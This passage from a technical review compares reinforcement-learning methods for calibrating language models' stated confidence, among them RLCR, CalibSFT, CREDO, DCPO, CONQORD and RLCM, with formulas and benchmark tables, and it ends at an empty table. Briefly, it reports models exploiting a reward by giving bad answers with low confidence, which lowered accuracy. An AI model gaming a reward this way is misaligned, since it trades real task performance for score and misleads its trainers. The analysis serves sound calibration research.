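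Both ECE and AUROC fell during training with RLCR. The same happened with CoCA, in which the model states its confidence before answering, and with DCPO, which rewards reasoning and confidence separately. Across the three methods, ECE fell from about 0.25 to between 0.08 and 0.14, while AUROC fell from between 0.71 and 0.74 to between 0.64 and 0.68. Wang and colleagues also counted the distinct confidence values among the eight rollouts for each question, and the average stayed below 5.3 out of a possible eight. That is not alarming by itself, but the count overstates the variety because it treats 0.90 and 0.95 as different values.

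Their explanation comes from how a policy gradient works. Suppose that, after a given question and answer, the model writes confidence $c_i$ with probability $q_i$, and that an adjustable score $\eta_i$ (a logit) controls this probability. Let $u_i$ be the expected reward for writing $c_i$, and let $J=\sum_i q_iu_i$ be the average over everything the model might write. Then

$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial\eta_i}=q_i\,(u_i-J)$$

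The gradient towards a better number is proportional to how often the model already writes it. Suppose an answer has a 0.3 chance of being correct, and the model writes a confidence of 0.9 in 98% of cases and 0.3 in the other 2%. The expected squared error is 0.57 at 0.9 and 0.21 at 0.3, so 0.3 is much better, but the gradient on its logit is only about 0.007. If the model wrote the two numbers equally often, the gradient would be 0.09, about thirteen times as large. Sampling makes the problem worse, because in 85% of groups of eight rollouts, no rollout writes 0.3.

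This result concerns the speed of learning, and the best policy under the reward is still the honest one. The formula also ignores any effect that learning on one question has on others. A real network uses the same weights for every question, so a low confidence value learned on one can spread to others.

RLCR did better on test questions than its training curves suggest. Its average AUROC over eight mathematics benchmarks was 0.824, against 0.719 for the untrained model and 0.732 for correctness-only training. The training filter may explain part of the difference between training and test. It kept only questions with both right and wrong answers among the eight rollouts, so curves computed on those questions would leave out the very easy and very hard ones, which are easiest to tell apart.

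But the bunching persisted on the tests. Three confidence values accounted for 68% of RLCR's answers on an average mathematics benchmark. On MinervaMath, a set of hard science and mathematics problems, accuracy was 39 points lower than on the easier MATH-500, but average confidence was only about 10 points lower. AUROC on MinervaMath was 0.616, barely above the untrained model's 0.608.

### Spreading the values before reinforcement learning

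The remedy that Wang and colleagues propose, CalibSFT, is a round of supervised training before the reinforcement learning. The untrained model answers each question 50 times, which gives a success rate $s$ for the question. Each response then gets a new confidence in place of the one the model wrote:

$$c^*=0.5\,s+0.5\,y$$

On a question with a success rate of 0.3, a correct response gets 0.65 and a wrong one gets 0.15. Across all questions, every correct response is above 0.5 and every wrong one is below it, so the new numbers rank the training responses perfectly. They are also unbiased for each question, because their expected value equals the success rate.

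The model solves many questions either every time or never, so 61% of the new confidence values are exactly 0 or 1. Training on them directly would replace the original bunching with bunching at those two values. Wang and colleagues therefore used 349 examples for each of 100 confidence values. They trained the model on the reasoning, answer and confidence in correct responses, but only on the confidence in wrong ones, so that it would not learn to repeat its mistakes.

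CalibSFT was tested with five reinforcement learning methods. ReDoubt is the log-score reward from *Rewarding Doubt*, applied after a model has finished training on correctness. In C3RL, the model writes its confidence as a whole number from 0 to 9. The table gives averages over the eight mathematics benchmarks, and each arrow points from the result without CalibSFT to the result with it.

| Method | AUROC | ECE | Share of answers with the three commonest values |
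|---|---|---|---|
| RLCR | 0.824 → 0.863 | 0.145 → 0.086 | 68% → 21% |
| ReDoubt | 0.811 → 0.870 | 0.169 → 0.143 | 92% → 24% |
| CoCA | 0.807 → 0.856 | 0.200 → 0.185 | 77% → 30% |
| DCPO | 0.782 → 0.851 | 0.122 → 0.104 | 81% → 42% |
| C3RL | 0.684 → 0.797 | 0.281 → 0.144 | 96% → 71% |

Every method improved on all three measures, and accuracy did not fall. Repeating the RLCR comparison with three random seeds gave nearly the same AUROCs. On eight benchmarks outside mathematics, the gains in AUROC were smaller, between 0.01 and 0.05.

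The improvement matters most to a user with a strict error limit. Wang and colleagues chose a confidence threshold on half of the questions, using a statistical bound meant to keep the error rate among accepted answers below 10%. They then measured coverage, the share of questions answered, on the other half. On the mathematics questions, CalibSFT raised coverage from 31% to 63% for RLCR and from 0% to 52% for CoCA. Perfect ranking would have allowed 82%.

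But more varied confidence is not always more informative. Before any reinforcement learning, a model trained on the balanced examples had an AUROC of 0.799, while one trained on the unbalanced examples had 0.817. Yet 92% of the unbalanced model's answers used just three confidence values, against 47% of the balanced model's. A reward with a bonus for varied scores could therefore increase variety without improving discrimination. Variety gives reinforcement learning more values to compare, but the reward still has to use correctness to put them in the right order.

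### Division by the group's standard deviation

GRPO can also push confidence to a few values because it divides rewards by the group's standard deviation. In *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, Bereket and Leskovec (2025) isolated this effect by training models to predict the probability of an event, with the log score as the reward.

Their synthetic experiment has 10,000 questions in 20 categories, each with its own event rate drawn at random between 0 and 1. The model is only a table of adjustable weights, with no earlier language training to influence it, and it chooses one of 99 probabilities, from 0.01 to 0.99, for each category. They also trained Qwen3-4B on results from a CRISPR screen, a laboratory experiment that disturbs genes and measures the effects on cells. The model predicted whether disturbing one gene would strongly affect a given feature of the cell. RLOO, one of the algorithms compared,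 subtracts the mean reward of the other rollouts but does not divide by the standard deviation.

| Algorithm | Synthetic: ECE | AUROC | CRISPR: ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 0.239 | 0.75 | 0.292 | 0.69 |
| GRPO without the division | 0.002 | 0.82 | 0.036 | 0.72 |
| RLOO | 0.002 | 0.82 | 0.040 | 0.72 |
| PPO | 0.005 | 0.82 | 0.038 | 0.72 |

In the synthetic experiment, standard GRPO ended up predicting 0.99 for every category with an event rate above one half and 0.01 for every other category. These predictions explain both its ECE and its AUROC. If event rates are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the predictions differ from them by about 0.24 on average, which is the ECE. The two values separate likely events from unlikely ones but tie all categories on the same side of one half, which limits AUROC to 0.75.

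To see why, suppose an event has a 0.7 chance of happening, and half the rollouts say 0.7 and half say 0.8. All rollouts in the group face the same outcome. If the event happens, 0.8 earns 0.13 more than 0.7 under the log score. If it does not, 0.8 earns 0.41 less. On average, 0.8 is worse by

$$0.3\times0.41-0.7\times0.13\approx0.03$$

With only two distinct rewards in each group, however, dividing by the standard deviation makes any gap between them the same size. The prediction of 0.8 gets an advantage of +1 when the event happens and −1 when it does not, or +0.4 on average. The division removes the extra penalty for being confidently wrong, so the more extreme prediction gets the higher average advantage. The same reversal occurs in this example with squared error, where 0.8 is worse by 0.01 before the division.

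With more than two values, the effect is less complete but has the same direction. Bereket and Leskovec show that once predictions concentrate above one half, rewards vary more in groups where the event did not happen, so the division shrinks the penalty for overconfidence more than the reward for it. This bias grows as the model becomes more overconfident. Without the division, the expected advantage is the true advantage times $(G-1)/G$ for a group of $G$ rollouts, so training still favors the honest probability.

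Rollouts for the same question can have different outcomes when a model states confidence in its own answer, unlike when it makes a forecast. The argument therefore applies most directly to groups whose answers are all right or all wrong. If a model answers a question correctly with probability 0.95, about two thirds of its groups of eight rollouts contain no error. Under RLCR, the rewards in such a group differ only through the stated confidence, and the division enlarges even tiny differences in favor of higher confidence.

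Removing the division therefore eliminates one source of overconfidence, but it cannot fully fix bunching. Wang and colleagues' filter had already discarded all-correct and all-wrong groups in the RLCR, CoCA and DCPO runs, and confidence still bunched. Finlay and colleagues trained without the division, and one of their two confidence estimates still collapsed.

### Scoring against the question or the answer

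A calibration reward of $-(c-t)^2$ needs a target $t$. RLCR uses the correctness of the individual answer, so $t$ is 1 or 0. The alternative target is the share of correct answers among all rollouts for the question. If five of eight rollouts are correct, the target is 0.625 for all eight.

The group target trains the model to distinguish questions by difficulty, but doesn't reward it for distinguishing right from wrong answers to the same question. The 0.9/0.3 model in the running example is already perfect by this standard, and its AUROC is 0.8125. To raise its AUROC, the model would have to recognize the wrong answers within the easy and hard groups, which only the single-answer target rewards. The group target is less noisy, however. For a question with a 0.5 chance of success, a single mark has a variance of 0.25, while the share of correct answers among eight rollouts has a variance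 of about 0.03.

Finlay and colleagues compared these targets while holding everything else as constant as possible. They trained a 7-billion- and a 30-billion-parameter model on 30,000 mathematics problems, using the same algorithm and the squared error throughout. The name ending in "-lite" marks a simplified version of an earlier method. In their own method, CALIBER, the model states its confidence twice. The confidence it states before reasoning is scored against the group's success rate, and the one it states after answering is scored against the single answer. The results are for the confidence stated after answering.

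| Method | Confidence stated | Target | 7B: ECE | AUROC | 30B: ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLCR | after answering | single answer | 0.092 | 0.753 | 0.029 | 0.807 |
| COREA-lite | after answering | group | 0.079 | 0.793 | 0.039 | 0.787 |
| DCPO-lite | after answering | average of both | 0.059 | 0.780 | 0.027 | 0.811 |
| CoCA-lite | before reasoning | group | 0.070 | 0.681 | 0.023 | 0.508 |
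| CALIBER | before and after | group, then single answer | 0.028 | 0.806 | 0.022 | 0.797 |

The group target gave the better AUROC at 7B and the single-answer target at 30B. On three question-answering sets outside the training data, the group target did better at both sizes, although one of the six margins was only 0.002. The extra distinction that the single-answer target rewards did not reliably improve discrimination. Much of the AUROC available on these tests probably comes from differences between questions, which the group target makes easier to learn because it is less noisy. Finlay and colleagues chose each method's checkpoint by its ECE and AUROC on the same mathematics questions the table reports, so small differences on those questions deserve little weight.

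CoCA-lite at 30B is a clear case of confidence collapse. Its ECE of 0.023 was nearly the lowest in the comparison, but its AUROC was at chance. Its Brier score was 0.143, almost the same as the 0.142 it would have had if it had given every answer a confidence of 0.828, its overall accuracy.

Finlay and colleagues met the same problem when they first trained CALIBER's early confidence together with its other rewards. The early estimates collapsed to a handful of values and never recovered. GRPO adds all the rewards before comparing rollouts, so differences in correctness far outweigh differences in calibration. For example, if the group's success rate is 0.75 and two rollouts state 0.80 and 0.82, their calibration rewards differ by only 0.0024, while a right and a wrong answer differ by 1 in the correctness reward. Training the early confidence alone first, for 400 steps at 7B and 100 at 30B,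 kept the values varied enough for the combined training to work.

Swapping CALIBER's two targets at 30B lowered AUROC on the mathematics test from 0.797 to 0.739 and raised ECE from 0.022 to 0.087. At 7B, AUROC fell only from 0.806 to 0.790, and ECE improved slightly. Outside mathematics, the original arrangement had lower ECE in all six comparisons, but the swapped version had higher AUROC in two.

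### Reading confidence from probabilities

Writing a number as text has a cost of its own. Fan, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Verbalized Confidence*, point out that a model samples the number, so it may write different confidences after exactly the same answer. If these have mean $\bar c$ and variance $v$, the expected squared error against a target $t$ is

$$(\bar c-t)^2+v$$

A model that writes 0.6 half the time and 0.8 the other half receives 0.01 less reward on average than one that always writes 0.7. The reward therefore favors writing one number in each situation, but doing so removes the variation that reinforcement learning needs to find better numbers. The reward does not require the same number in different situations, yet Fan and colleagues found that the written values were bunched after training, with RLCR's confidence providing only 15 distinct thresholds across their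 mathematics tests.

Some of the lost information is still in the model's token probabilities. Fan and colleagues averaged all possible digits, weighted by their probabilities, instead of using only the digit the model wrote. On mathematics, this raised RLCR's AUROC from 0.831 to 0.852 with no further training. The correctness-only model improved from 0.775 to 0.864, higher than RLCR scored with its written digits. Its ECE stayed close to 0.19, so averaging improved the ranking of its answers but did not correct its overconfidence. Wang and colleagues used a similar average and found a smaller gain for RLCR, from 0.824 to 0.836.

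The method that Fan and colleagues propose, CREDO, does away with the written number. After the answer and a short analysis of its uncertainty, the model reaches a position reserved for one of two special tokens, $H$ for high and $L$ for low. The confidence is the probability of $H$ relative to the two together:

$$c=\frac{P(H)}{P(H)+P(L)}=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(z_H-z_L)}}$$

Here $z_H$ and $z_L$ are the model's logits for the tokens. Because $c$ is differentiable with respect to the model's weights, CREDO can train the confidence by ordinary regression, using the squared distance from a target halfway between the answer's correctness and the group's success rate. If $c$ is 0.9 and the target is 0.15, the gradient pushes $c$ down even if no rollout has produced a low number, which removes the difficulty Wang and colleagues identified.

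Reinforcement learning still trains the answers and the written analysis. CREDO gives more weight to answers whose outcome is far from the stated confidence, on the reasoning that the model can learn more from surprising successes and failures.

On Qwen3-8B with one random seed, CREDO's AUROC on mathematics was 0.933, compared with 0.837 for RLCR and 0.846 for DCPO. On code it was 0.869, compared with three-seed averages of 0.815 for RLCR and 0.776 for DCPO. CREDO also did better on AURC over three seeds, where lower is better. Its AURC on mathematics was 0.026, compared with 0.059 for RLCR and 0.050 for DCPO. On code it was 0.168, compared with 0.214 for RLCR and 0.213 for DCPO. CREDO had hundreds of distinct thresholds in both domains.

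Part of the improvement comes from the readout and part from the regression. When Fan and colleagues kept the two tokens but trained them only through a reward, AUROC on mathematics was 0.869 and ECE was 0.262. With regression, ECE was 0.094. When they kept the regression but applied it to the average of written digits, AUROC was only 0.671. A continuous value is evidently not enough if it comes from tokens that are also used to write out a number.

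CREDO's drawback is that the model no longer writes its confidence as text. Software must read the token probabilities and display the result, so CREDO does not work through an interface that returns only text.

### Separate rewards and separate predictors

Decoupled Calibration Policy Optimization (DCPO), by Ma and colleagues, still has the model write its confidence as a number, but trains that number separately from the answer. It rewards the reasoning and answer tokens for correctness, and the confidence tokens for closeness to a mixture of the answer's correctness and the group's success rate. GRPO then compares each kind of reward within the group and applies the result only to the corresponding tokens.

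Applying a squared error only to the confidence tokens removes much of the noise from the confidence signal. At confidence 0.6, the gap in reward between a right and a wrong answer is 0.2, compared with 1.2 under RLCR. Because this calibration reward doesn't apply to the answer tokens, it also cannot directly favor a deliberately wrong answer.

As Fan and colleagues give the formula, however, DCPO uses the absolute distance from the target and not its square:

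$$R_{\text{conf}}=-\bigl|c-\bigl(\lambda\bar y+(1-\lambda)y\bigr)\bigr|$$

where $\bar y$ is the group's success rate. Absolute distance is not a proper scoring rule. Take $\lambda=0.5$ and a question with a success rate of 0.6. The target is about 0.8 for a right answer and 0.3 for a wrong one. If the model knows only how hard the question is, its best choice is the more likely target, 0.8, although the honest confidence is 0.6. CREDO and DCPO-lite both use the mixed target with a squared error, which avoids this jump.

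DCPO showed no consistent advantage over RLCR in discrimination in the experiments. Fan and colleagues measured an AUROC of 0.848 for DCPO and 0.831 for RLCR on mathematics, but 0.776 for DCPO and 0.815 for RLCR on code. In Wang and colleagues' mathematics tests, DCPO scored 0.782 and RLCR 0.824. DCPO-lite scored slightly higher than RLCR at both model sizes, but it used a single combined reward, so its result reflects only the mixed target.

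A companion confidence model takes the separation further by using a second predictor to estimate whether the first model's answer is right. The predictor learns from finished answers and their correctness labels by ordinary supervised training, so it doesn't depend on which confidence values the first model tends to write, and it doesn't affect the answers. The separate classifier of Damani and colleagues is one example. It had a higher AUROC than RLCR after training on mathematics but not on HotpotQA.

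Fan and colleagues tested a lighter version, a separate output layer on a model trained only for correctness. It had an AUROC of 0.902 on mathematics and 0.832 on code. CREDO was better on both, but on mathematics the added layer comfortably beat the written confidence of RLCR and DCPO with the same seed. A model trained without any confidence reward could therefore provide much of what those methods are meant to teach. A full companion model has to run beside the first one, which adds computation to every answer, whereas an output layer adds little computation but requires access to the model's internals.

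### What a ranking term could change

Ranking terms can make better use of the small variation that remains when confidence has bunched. Suppose a wrong answer gets a confidence of 0.92 in one rollout and 0.90 in another, and a right answer gets 0.91. The squared error for the wrong answer is only 0.036 lower at 0.90, but the wrong answer now ranks below the right one. A reward based on order can make this small change count as much as a large one.

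Scoring confidence against the group's success rate doesn't reward the model for telling right answers from wrong answers to the same question. A ranking term that compares those answers adds that reward. Comparing answers to different questions can also strengthen the incentive to distinguish easy questions from hard ones, which is weak under RLCR when the questions have similar chances of success.

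The model's prior over confidence values is harder to overcome with a ranking term. In the gradient $q_i(u_i-J)$, the term can increase the difference in reward, but the gradient is still scaled by $q_i$, the probability of confidence value $i$, so rare values get little update. If all eight rollouts for a question give 0.9, they provide no information about the reward for 0.3, whatever the reward formula. Starting with a broader spread of confidence values or using a differentiable readout addresses that problem directly.

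A ranking term also does not correct the bias from dividing by the standard deviation, because GRPO applies the division after adding up the reward. Nor can the term separate answers more finely than the confidence scale allows, because two answers with the same confidence remain tied however large the reward for ranking one above the other. When Wang and colleagues restricted RLCR to the labels low, medium and high, AUROC on mathematics was 0.736, compared with 0.818 for numbers with two decimals.

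## Pairwise losses that demand a confidence margin

The simplest ranking term takes two answers, a better one with confidence $c_1$ and a worse one with confidence $c_2$. It charges a loss unless the first confidence exceeds the second by at least a margin $m$:

$$\ell=\max\bigl(0,\;m-(c_1-c_2)\bigr)$$

Suppose a right answer has a confidence of 0.91, a wrong one has 0.92, and the margin is 0.05. The gap is −0.01, so the loss is 0.06. If the right answer's confidence rises to 0.95, the gap is 0.03 and the loss falls to 0.02. At 0.97 the loss reaches zero, and any further increase changes nothing. The graph is a sloping line that turns flat at one point, which is why the formula is known as a hinge loss. (A logistic curve can replace the hinge and smooth out the corner.)

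While the hinge loss is above zero, each 0.01 added to the right answer's confidence lowers the loss by 0.01, however close the right and wrong answers' confidences are. The loss therefore still responds to small differences when confidences have bunched together.

A positive margin penalizes a model for giving every answer the same confidence. A model that writes 0.6 beside every answer has zero loss when $m=0$, but a loss of 0.05 on every pair when $m=0.05$, and no other constant does better. Because the loss depends only on the gap between the two confidences, 0.52 and 0.47 satisfy it as well as 0.95 and 0.90, so calibration has to come from another part of the training.

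### Ranking losses for image classifiers

*Confidence-Aware Learning for Deep Neural Networks* (Moon et al., 2020) applied the idea to image classifiers before it was used in language models. A classifier's confidence is usually the probability it assigns to the predicted class. A large network soon classifies nearly all of its training images correctly, which leaves few wrong answers to compare with right ones. Moon and colleagues therefore ranked images by how often the network had classified them correctly so far in training. The more often the network gets an image right, the easier that image probably is.

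Let $f_i$ be the share of passes in which the network has classified image $i$ correctly, and $c_i$ its current confidence. For a pair with $f_i>f_j$, the Correctness Ranking Loss is

$$\ell_{ij}=\max\bigl(0,\;(f_i-f_j)-(c_i-c_j)\bigr)$$

and it is zero if $f_i=f_j$. The margin is now the difference between the two shares. If the network has been right about one image in 90% of passes and about another in 40%, their confidences should differ by at least 0.5. Confidences of 0.95 and 0.85 would cost 0.4. Two images that the network always gets right need no gap at all.

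Comparing all pairs in a batch of 128 images would take 8,128 comparisons at each step. Moon and colleagues paired each image only with the next one in the batch, and the last with the first, which gives 128 pairs. They added the pairwise loss to the ordinary classification loss with equal weight.

They tested it on three image datasets with three network designs each, training every network five times. AURC fell in all nine cases. For a DenseNet on CIFAR-100, which has 100 kinds of object, it fell from 0.072 to 0.062. Higher accuracy also lowers AURC, and this network's accuracy rose from 75.4% to 76.8%. But the ranking itself improved, because the excess over the best AURC possible at each network's accuracy fell in all nine cases. ECE fell in all nine as well, from 0.127 to 0.086 for the DenseNet, although methods that average 50 randomized predictions per image calibrated that network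 better.

An earlier experiment was less favorable to ranking. In *Addressing Failure Prediction by Learning Model Confidence*, Corbière, Thome and colleagues (2019) trained a second network, ConfidNet, to detect the errors of an already trained image classifier. ConfidNet learned to predict the probability the classifier gave to the true class, which tends to be high for right predictions and low for wrong ones. They trained it with squared error and compared this with three losses that use only whether each prediction was right: cross-entropy, a variant of it that gives more weight to hard examples, and a ranking loss computed within each batch.

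Corbière and colleagues mainly measured the area under the precision-recall curve for finding errors, where higher is better. Squared error scored 49.9% on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, and 50.5% on CamVid, a set of road scenes. Cross-entropy scored 48.0% and 49.0%. They say the other two losses gave similar results. *Confidence Estimation via Auxiliary Models* (2020), a later account of the method, suggests that the true-class probability helped because it carries more detail than a right-or-wrong label, especially when errors are rare.

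This is consistent with the success of the Correctness Ranking Loss, which also replaces the right-or-wrong label with a graded quantity. The two studies are too different to compare directly, but they suggest that the information in the target matters at least as much as whether the loss compares examples.

### CONQORD's order-preserving reward

Tao, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *When to Trust LLMs*, brought pairwise comparison to verbalized confidence. They first trained a reward model to prefer good answers with a confidence of 0.9 and bad answers with 0.1. Using it to train Llama-2 7B lowered ECE but also lowered accuracy, probably because a bad answer with low confidence was an easy way to earn the reward. Their next method, CONQORD, scores quality separately. A model trained on human preferences gives each response a quality score $Q_i$, and the confidence reward compares the response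 with all the others:

$$R_i=\sum_{j\ne i}(c_i-c_j)(Q_i-Q_j)$$

The full reward is $Q_i+0.4R_i$. Each product is positive when the better response has the higher confidence and negative when it has the lower confidence. If all the confidences are equal, $R_i$ is zero for every response.

Unlike a hinge, this reward keeps increasing as the gap between correctly ordered confidences widens. With the other responses fixed, it is linear in $c_i$, increasing if the response is better than average and decreasing if it is worse, so the best confidence is always 1 or 0. Because the product includes the size of $Q_i-Q_j$, one extreme quality score can outweigh many ordinary ones, although Tao and colleagues describe the reward as robust to outliers because it preserves order.

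They tested CONQORD on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, and on 500 questions from Natural Questions. Each arrow in the table points from the original model to the trained one. The rank correlation measures how closely confidence tracks accuracy, as judged by GPT-4, and zero means no relation.

| Model | TruthfulQA: ECE | Rank correlation | Natural Questions: ECE | Rank correlation |
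|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 7B | 0.633 → 0.186 | 0.02 → 0.11 | 0.459 → 0.227 | 0.08 → 0.18 |
| Zephyr 7B | 0.213 → 0.147 | 0.38 → 0.41 | 0.359 → 0.237 | 0.15 → 0.30 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.338 → 0.023 | 0.03 → 0.15 | 0.226 → 0.028 | 0.22 → 0.24 |
| Llama-2 13B | 0.589 → 0.494 | 0.06 → 0.18 | 0.389 → 0.292 | 0.04 → 0.12 |

Accuracy changed by about one point or less, except for Zephyr on TruthfulQA, where it fell by five points. The correlations all rose, but most remained weak. If GPT-4 marked answers only as right or wrong, Mistral's correlation of 0.15 on TruthfulQA corresponds to an AUROC of at most about 0.59. Its ECE of 0.023 looks excellent by comparison, so most of its gain came from a better overall level of confidence.

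$R_i$ does not push confidence toward that level, since adding the same amount to every confidence leaves the reward unchanged. The original models were very overconfident, so lowering confidence on below-average responses would have reduced ECE as a side effect. On TruthfulQA, Llama-2 13B's ranking improved about as much as Mistral's, but its ECE hardly fell, staying near 0.5.

### Comparing rollouts for the same question

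In GRPO, the eight or so rollouts for a question already form a set of comparable answers. Cui, Yang and Zhu (2026), in *Ranking-Aware Calibration for Reliable Multimodal Reinforcement Learning*, use them to train models that answer questions about images. Each rollout $i$ has a written confidence $c_i$, a mark $y_i$ for correctness, and a check that it follows the required format. The valid pairs consist of one right and one wrong answer to the same question, both in the proper format:

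$$\mathcal Q=\{(i,j):\;y_i=1,\;y_j=0,\;\text{both well formed}\}$$

The ranking loss for the question is the average hinge loss over these pairs, with a margin of 0.05:

$$L_{\text{rank}}=\frac1{|\mathcal Q|}\sum_{(i,j)\in\mathcal Q}\max\bigl(0,\;0.05-(c_i-c_j)\bigr)$$

If there are no valid pairs, the loss is zero.

This average is the same for every rollout in the group, so GRPO would cancel it by subtracting the group mean. Cui and colleagues instead give each rollout the accumulated losses of the pairs it belongs to. They don't give a formula, but this seems to mean a penalty equal to the sum of those losses. They weight the penalty by 0.2 and add it to the correctness reward.

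Suppose the margin is 0.05, two right answers have confidences of 0.95 and 0.90, and two wrong ones have 0.93 and 0.80. Two of the four right-wrong pairs violate the margin. The right answer at 0.90 is 0.03 below the wrong one at 0.93, so that pair's loss is 0.08. The right answer at 0.95 is only 0.02 above the same wrong answer, so that pair's loss is 0.03.

| Rollout | Sum of pair losses | Change in reward |
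|---|---|---|
| Right, 0.95 | 0.03 | −0.006 |
| Right, 0.90 | 0.08 | −0.016 |
| Wrong, 0.93 | 0.11 | −0.022 |
| Wrong, 0.80 | 0 | 0 |

The more confident of the two right answers now gets a higher reward, as does the less confident of the two wrong answers. These differences are small compared with the full point for a correct answer.

If all the rollouts state the same confidence, the pair losses are positive but don't indicate which confidence would be better. With two right and six wrong answers at 0.9, each right answer belongs to six tied pairs and loses 0.06, while each wrong one belongs to two and loses 0.02. Each answer's penalty depends only on how many pairs it belongs to. An image classifier avoids this problem because its confidence is a differentiable output, so the hinge loss can push tied values apart.

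Cui and colleagues argue that comparing answers is better than training each confidence towards its answer's correctness label, because a label of 0 or 1 is not a calibrated probability. This objection to using labels is weaker than it sounds, because squared error is a proper scoring rule, so its expected value is lowest when the confidence equals the probability that the answer is correct.

### Comparing clean and corrupted images

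The second term in Ranking-Aware Calibration compares different inputs. The model answers the same question about a clean image and about a corrupted copy, with noise, fog, heavy compression or another of eight kinds of damage. For the $k$-th rollout of each, the loss is

$$\ell_k=\max\bigl(0,\;c_k^{\text{corrupted}}-c_k^{\text{clean}}+m_{\text{corr}}+\alpha s\bigr)$$

where $s$ is the severity of the damage, from 0 to 1, and $m_{\text{corr}}$ and $\alpha$ set the required drop in confidence. The worse the damage, the larger the drop has to be. Correctness doesn't enter this loss, so it applies to every pair of rollouts.

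Cui and colleagues trained three models on multiple-choice questions and tested them on six benchmarks, using clean images and images with five levels of damage. The table gives averages over all of these. As a check, the last column uses the earlier formula for constant confidence to give the Brier score of a constant with the same accuracy and ECE as the model.

| Model and training | Accuracy | ECE | Brier | Brier of a matching constant |
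|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL-3.5-8B, correctness only | 43.8% | 0.359 | 0.386 | 0.375 |
| with ranking term | 55.7% | 0.336 | 0.336 | 0.360 |
| with corruption term | 52.0% | 0.358 | 0.358 | 0.378 |
| with both | 54.4% | 0.311 | 0.316 | 0.345 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B, correctness only | 51.4% | 0.329 | 0.349 | 0.358 |
| with ranking term | 54.4% | 0.340 | 0.359 | 0.364 |
| with corruption term | 50.8% | 0.305 | 0.326 | 0.343 |
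| with both | 58.0% | 0.294 | 0.314 | 0.330 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, correctness only | 62.6% | 0.330 | 0.342 | 0.343 |
| with ranking term | 65.6% | 0.340 | 0.352 | 0.341 |
| with corruption term | 62.0% | 0.305 | 0.319 | 0.329 |
| with both | 63.4% | 0.284 | 0.300 | 0.313 |

The ranking term's clearest effect was on accuracy, which rose by three points for each Qwen model and by twelve for InternVL. Cui and colleagues attribute these gains to the model learning to distinguish good reasoning from bad. That cannot fully explain InternVL's gain, because the corruption term does not depend on correctness and still raised InternVL's accuracy by eight points.

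On its own, the ranking term slightly worsened ECE and the Brier score for both Qwen models. Cui and colleagues do not report AUROC, so the effect on discrimination has to be inferred from the Brier score. A model that separated right from wrong answers well would usually score clearly below the matching constant in the last column. The 7-billion-parameter Qwen model with the ranking term scores above it. This check is rough, since averaging over benchmarks and uneven miscalibration can hide some discrimination, but it gives no sign that the term improved discrimination in the Qwen models. InternVL moved from above its constant to below it, which is some evidence of improvement.

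Even the best-calibrated versions were very overconfident. With both terms, the larger Qwen model had a Brier score of 0.300. It would have scored a better 0.232 by stating 63.4% confidence, equal to its accuracy, on every answer. Cui and colleagues did not compare their method with RLCR or another scoring rule, so their results cannot show what ranking adds to a scoring rule.

The corruption term improved calibration more reliably, though perhaps not for the intended reason. Under correctness-only training, the larger Qwen model's accuracy was 63.0% on clean images and 61.8% on badly damaged ones, so a well-calibrated model's confidence should have been only slightly lower on the damaged images. Adding the term reduced the model's ECE by 0.024 on clean images and 0.026 on badly damaged ones. These similar reductions suggest that the term mainly lowered an already overconfident model's confidence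 on both kinds of image.

Both terms needed careful weighting. For the same Qwen model, raising the ranking weight above 0.2 reduced accuracy and worsened ECE. Raising the corruption weight from 0.3 to 0.4 cut accuracy from 63.4% to 58.9%.

### Comparing steps in one reasoning trace

*Process Supervision of Confidence Margin for Calibrated LLM Reasoning* (Wang, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) introduces Reinforcement Learning with Confidence Margin (RLCM), which compares points within a single rollout. In a long reasoning trace, the model may start badly and find the right approach later. RLCM is meant to make confidence higher at the points where the model could already answer correctly.

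To label these points, the method cuts the trace at several places. At each cut $b$, it closes the reasoning, prompts the model for a final answer, and samples four short completions. The share that are correct, $Y_b$, estimates how likely the model is to be right if it stops there. A small network called a probe predicts $Y_b$ from the model's internal state at the cut, and this prediction, $C_b$, is the confidence. The probe is trained with cross-entropy, a proper scoring rule, and its gradients do not reach the language model.

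The language model learns through the reward. Cuts with $Y_b\ge\frac12$ form the set $B^+$ and the others form $B^-$. The margin reward is the difference between the average confidence in the two sets, with an empty set counting as zero:

$$R_{\text{margin}}=\frac1{|B^+|}\sum_{b\in B^+}C_b-\frac1{|B^-|}\sum_{b\in B^-}C_b$$

Suppose a trace has five cuts with success shares of 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1, and the probe gives confidences of 0.2, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9. The average confidence is 0.7 for the last three cuts and 0.25 for the first two, so the margin reward is 0.45. RLCM multiplies this by 0.1 and adds the result to a reward of 1 for a correct final answer or −1 for a wrong one.

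Despite the name, more separation always increases the reward in this formula, which has no hinge or minimum gap. Unlike with a ranking reward on written confidence, the model can change $C_b$ only by producing reasoning that leads to a different internal state. The reward therefore favors traces in which the probe clearly separates promising points from unpromising ones, while the probe's own loss keeps the values close to probabilities.

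Wang, Zuo and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model on mathematics. They compared RLCM with correctness-only GRPO, RLCR and C²GSPG, which takes confidence from the average probability of the response's tokens. The table shows averages over five mathematics benchmarks and results on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions.

| Method | Confidence from | Mathematics: accuracy | ECE | GPQA: accuracy | ECE |
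|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | probe | 54.3% | 0.101 | 28.0% | 0.263 |
| Correctness only | probe | 62.1% | 0.130 | 36.0% | 0.054 |
| RLCR | written number | 61.0% | 0.189 | 17.3% | 0.517 |
| C²GSPG | token probabilities | 61.8% | 0.232 | 32.6% | 0.471 |
| RLCM | probe | 61.8% | 0.091 | 37.1% | 0.044 |

Most of the gap between RLCM and RLCR comes from the probe, since correctness-only training with a probe also had a lower ECE than RLCR. It is fairer to compare RLCM with the correctness-only model that has a probe. RLCM's ECE on mathematics was 0.091, compared with 0.130 for that model, at nearly the same accuracy. The conditions were still not quite equal, because the correctness-only model's probe was trained afterward on rollouts from 80 problems, while RLCM's was trained throughout.

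A second experiment used the same kind of probe for every variant and changed only the reward. The Brier variants penalize the squared difference between the probe's confidence and correctness. The final-answer margin rewards the probe's confidence when the answer is right and has no effect when it is wrong.

| Reward on the probe's confidence | OlympiadBench: accuracy | ECE | AIME 2024: accuracy | ECE | AIME 2025: accuracy | ECE |
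|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
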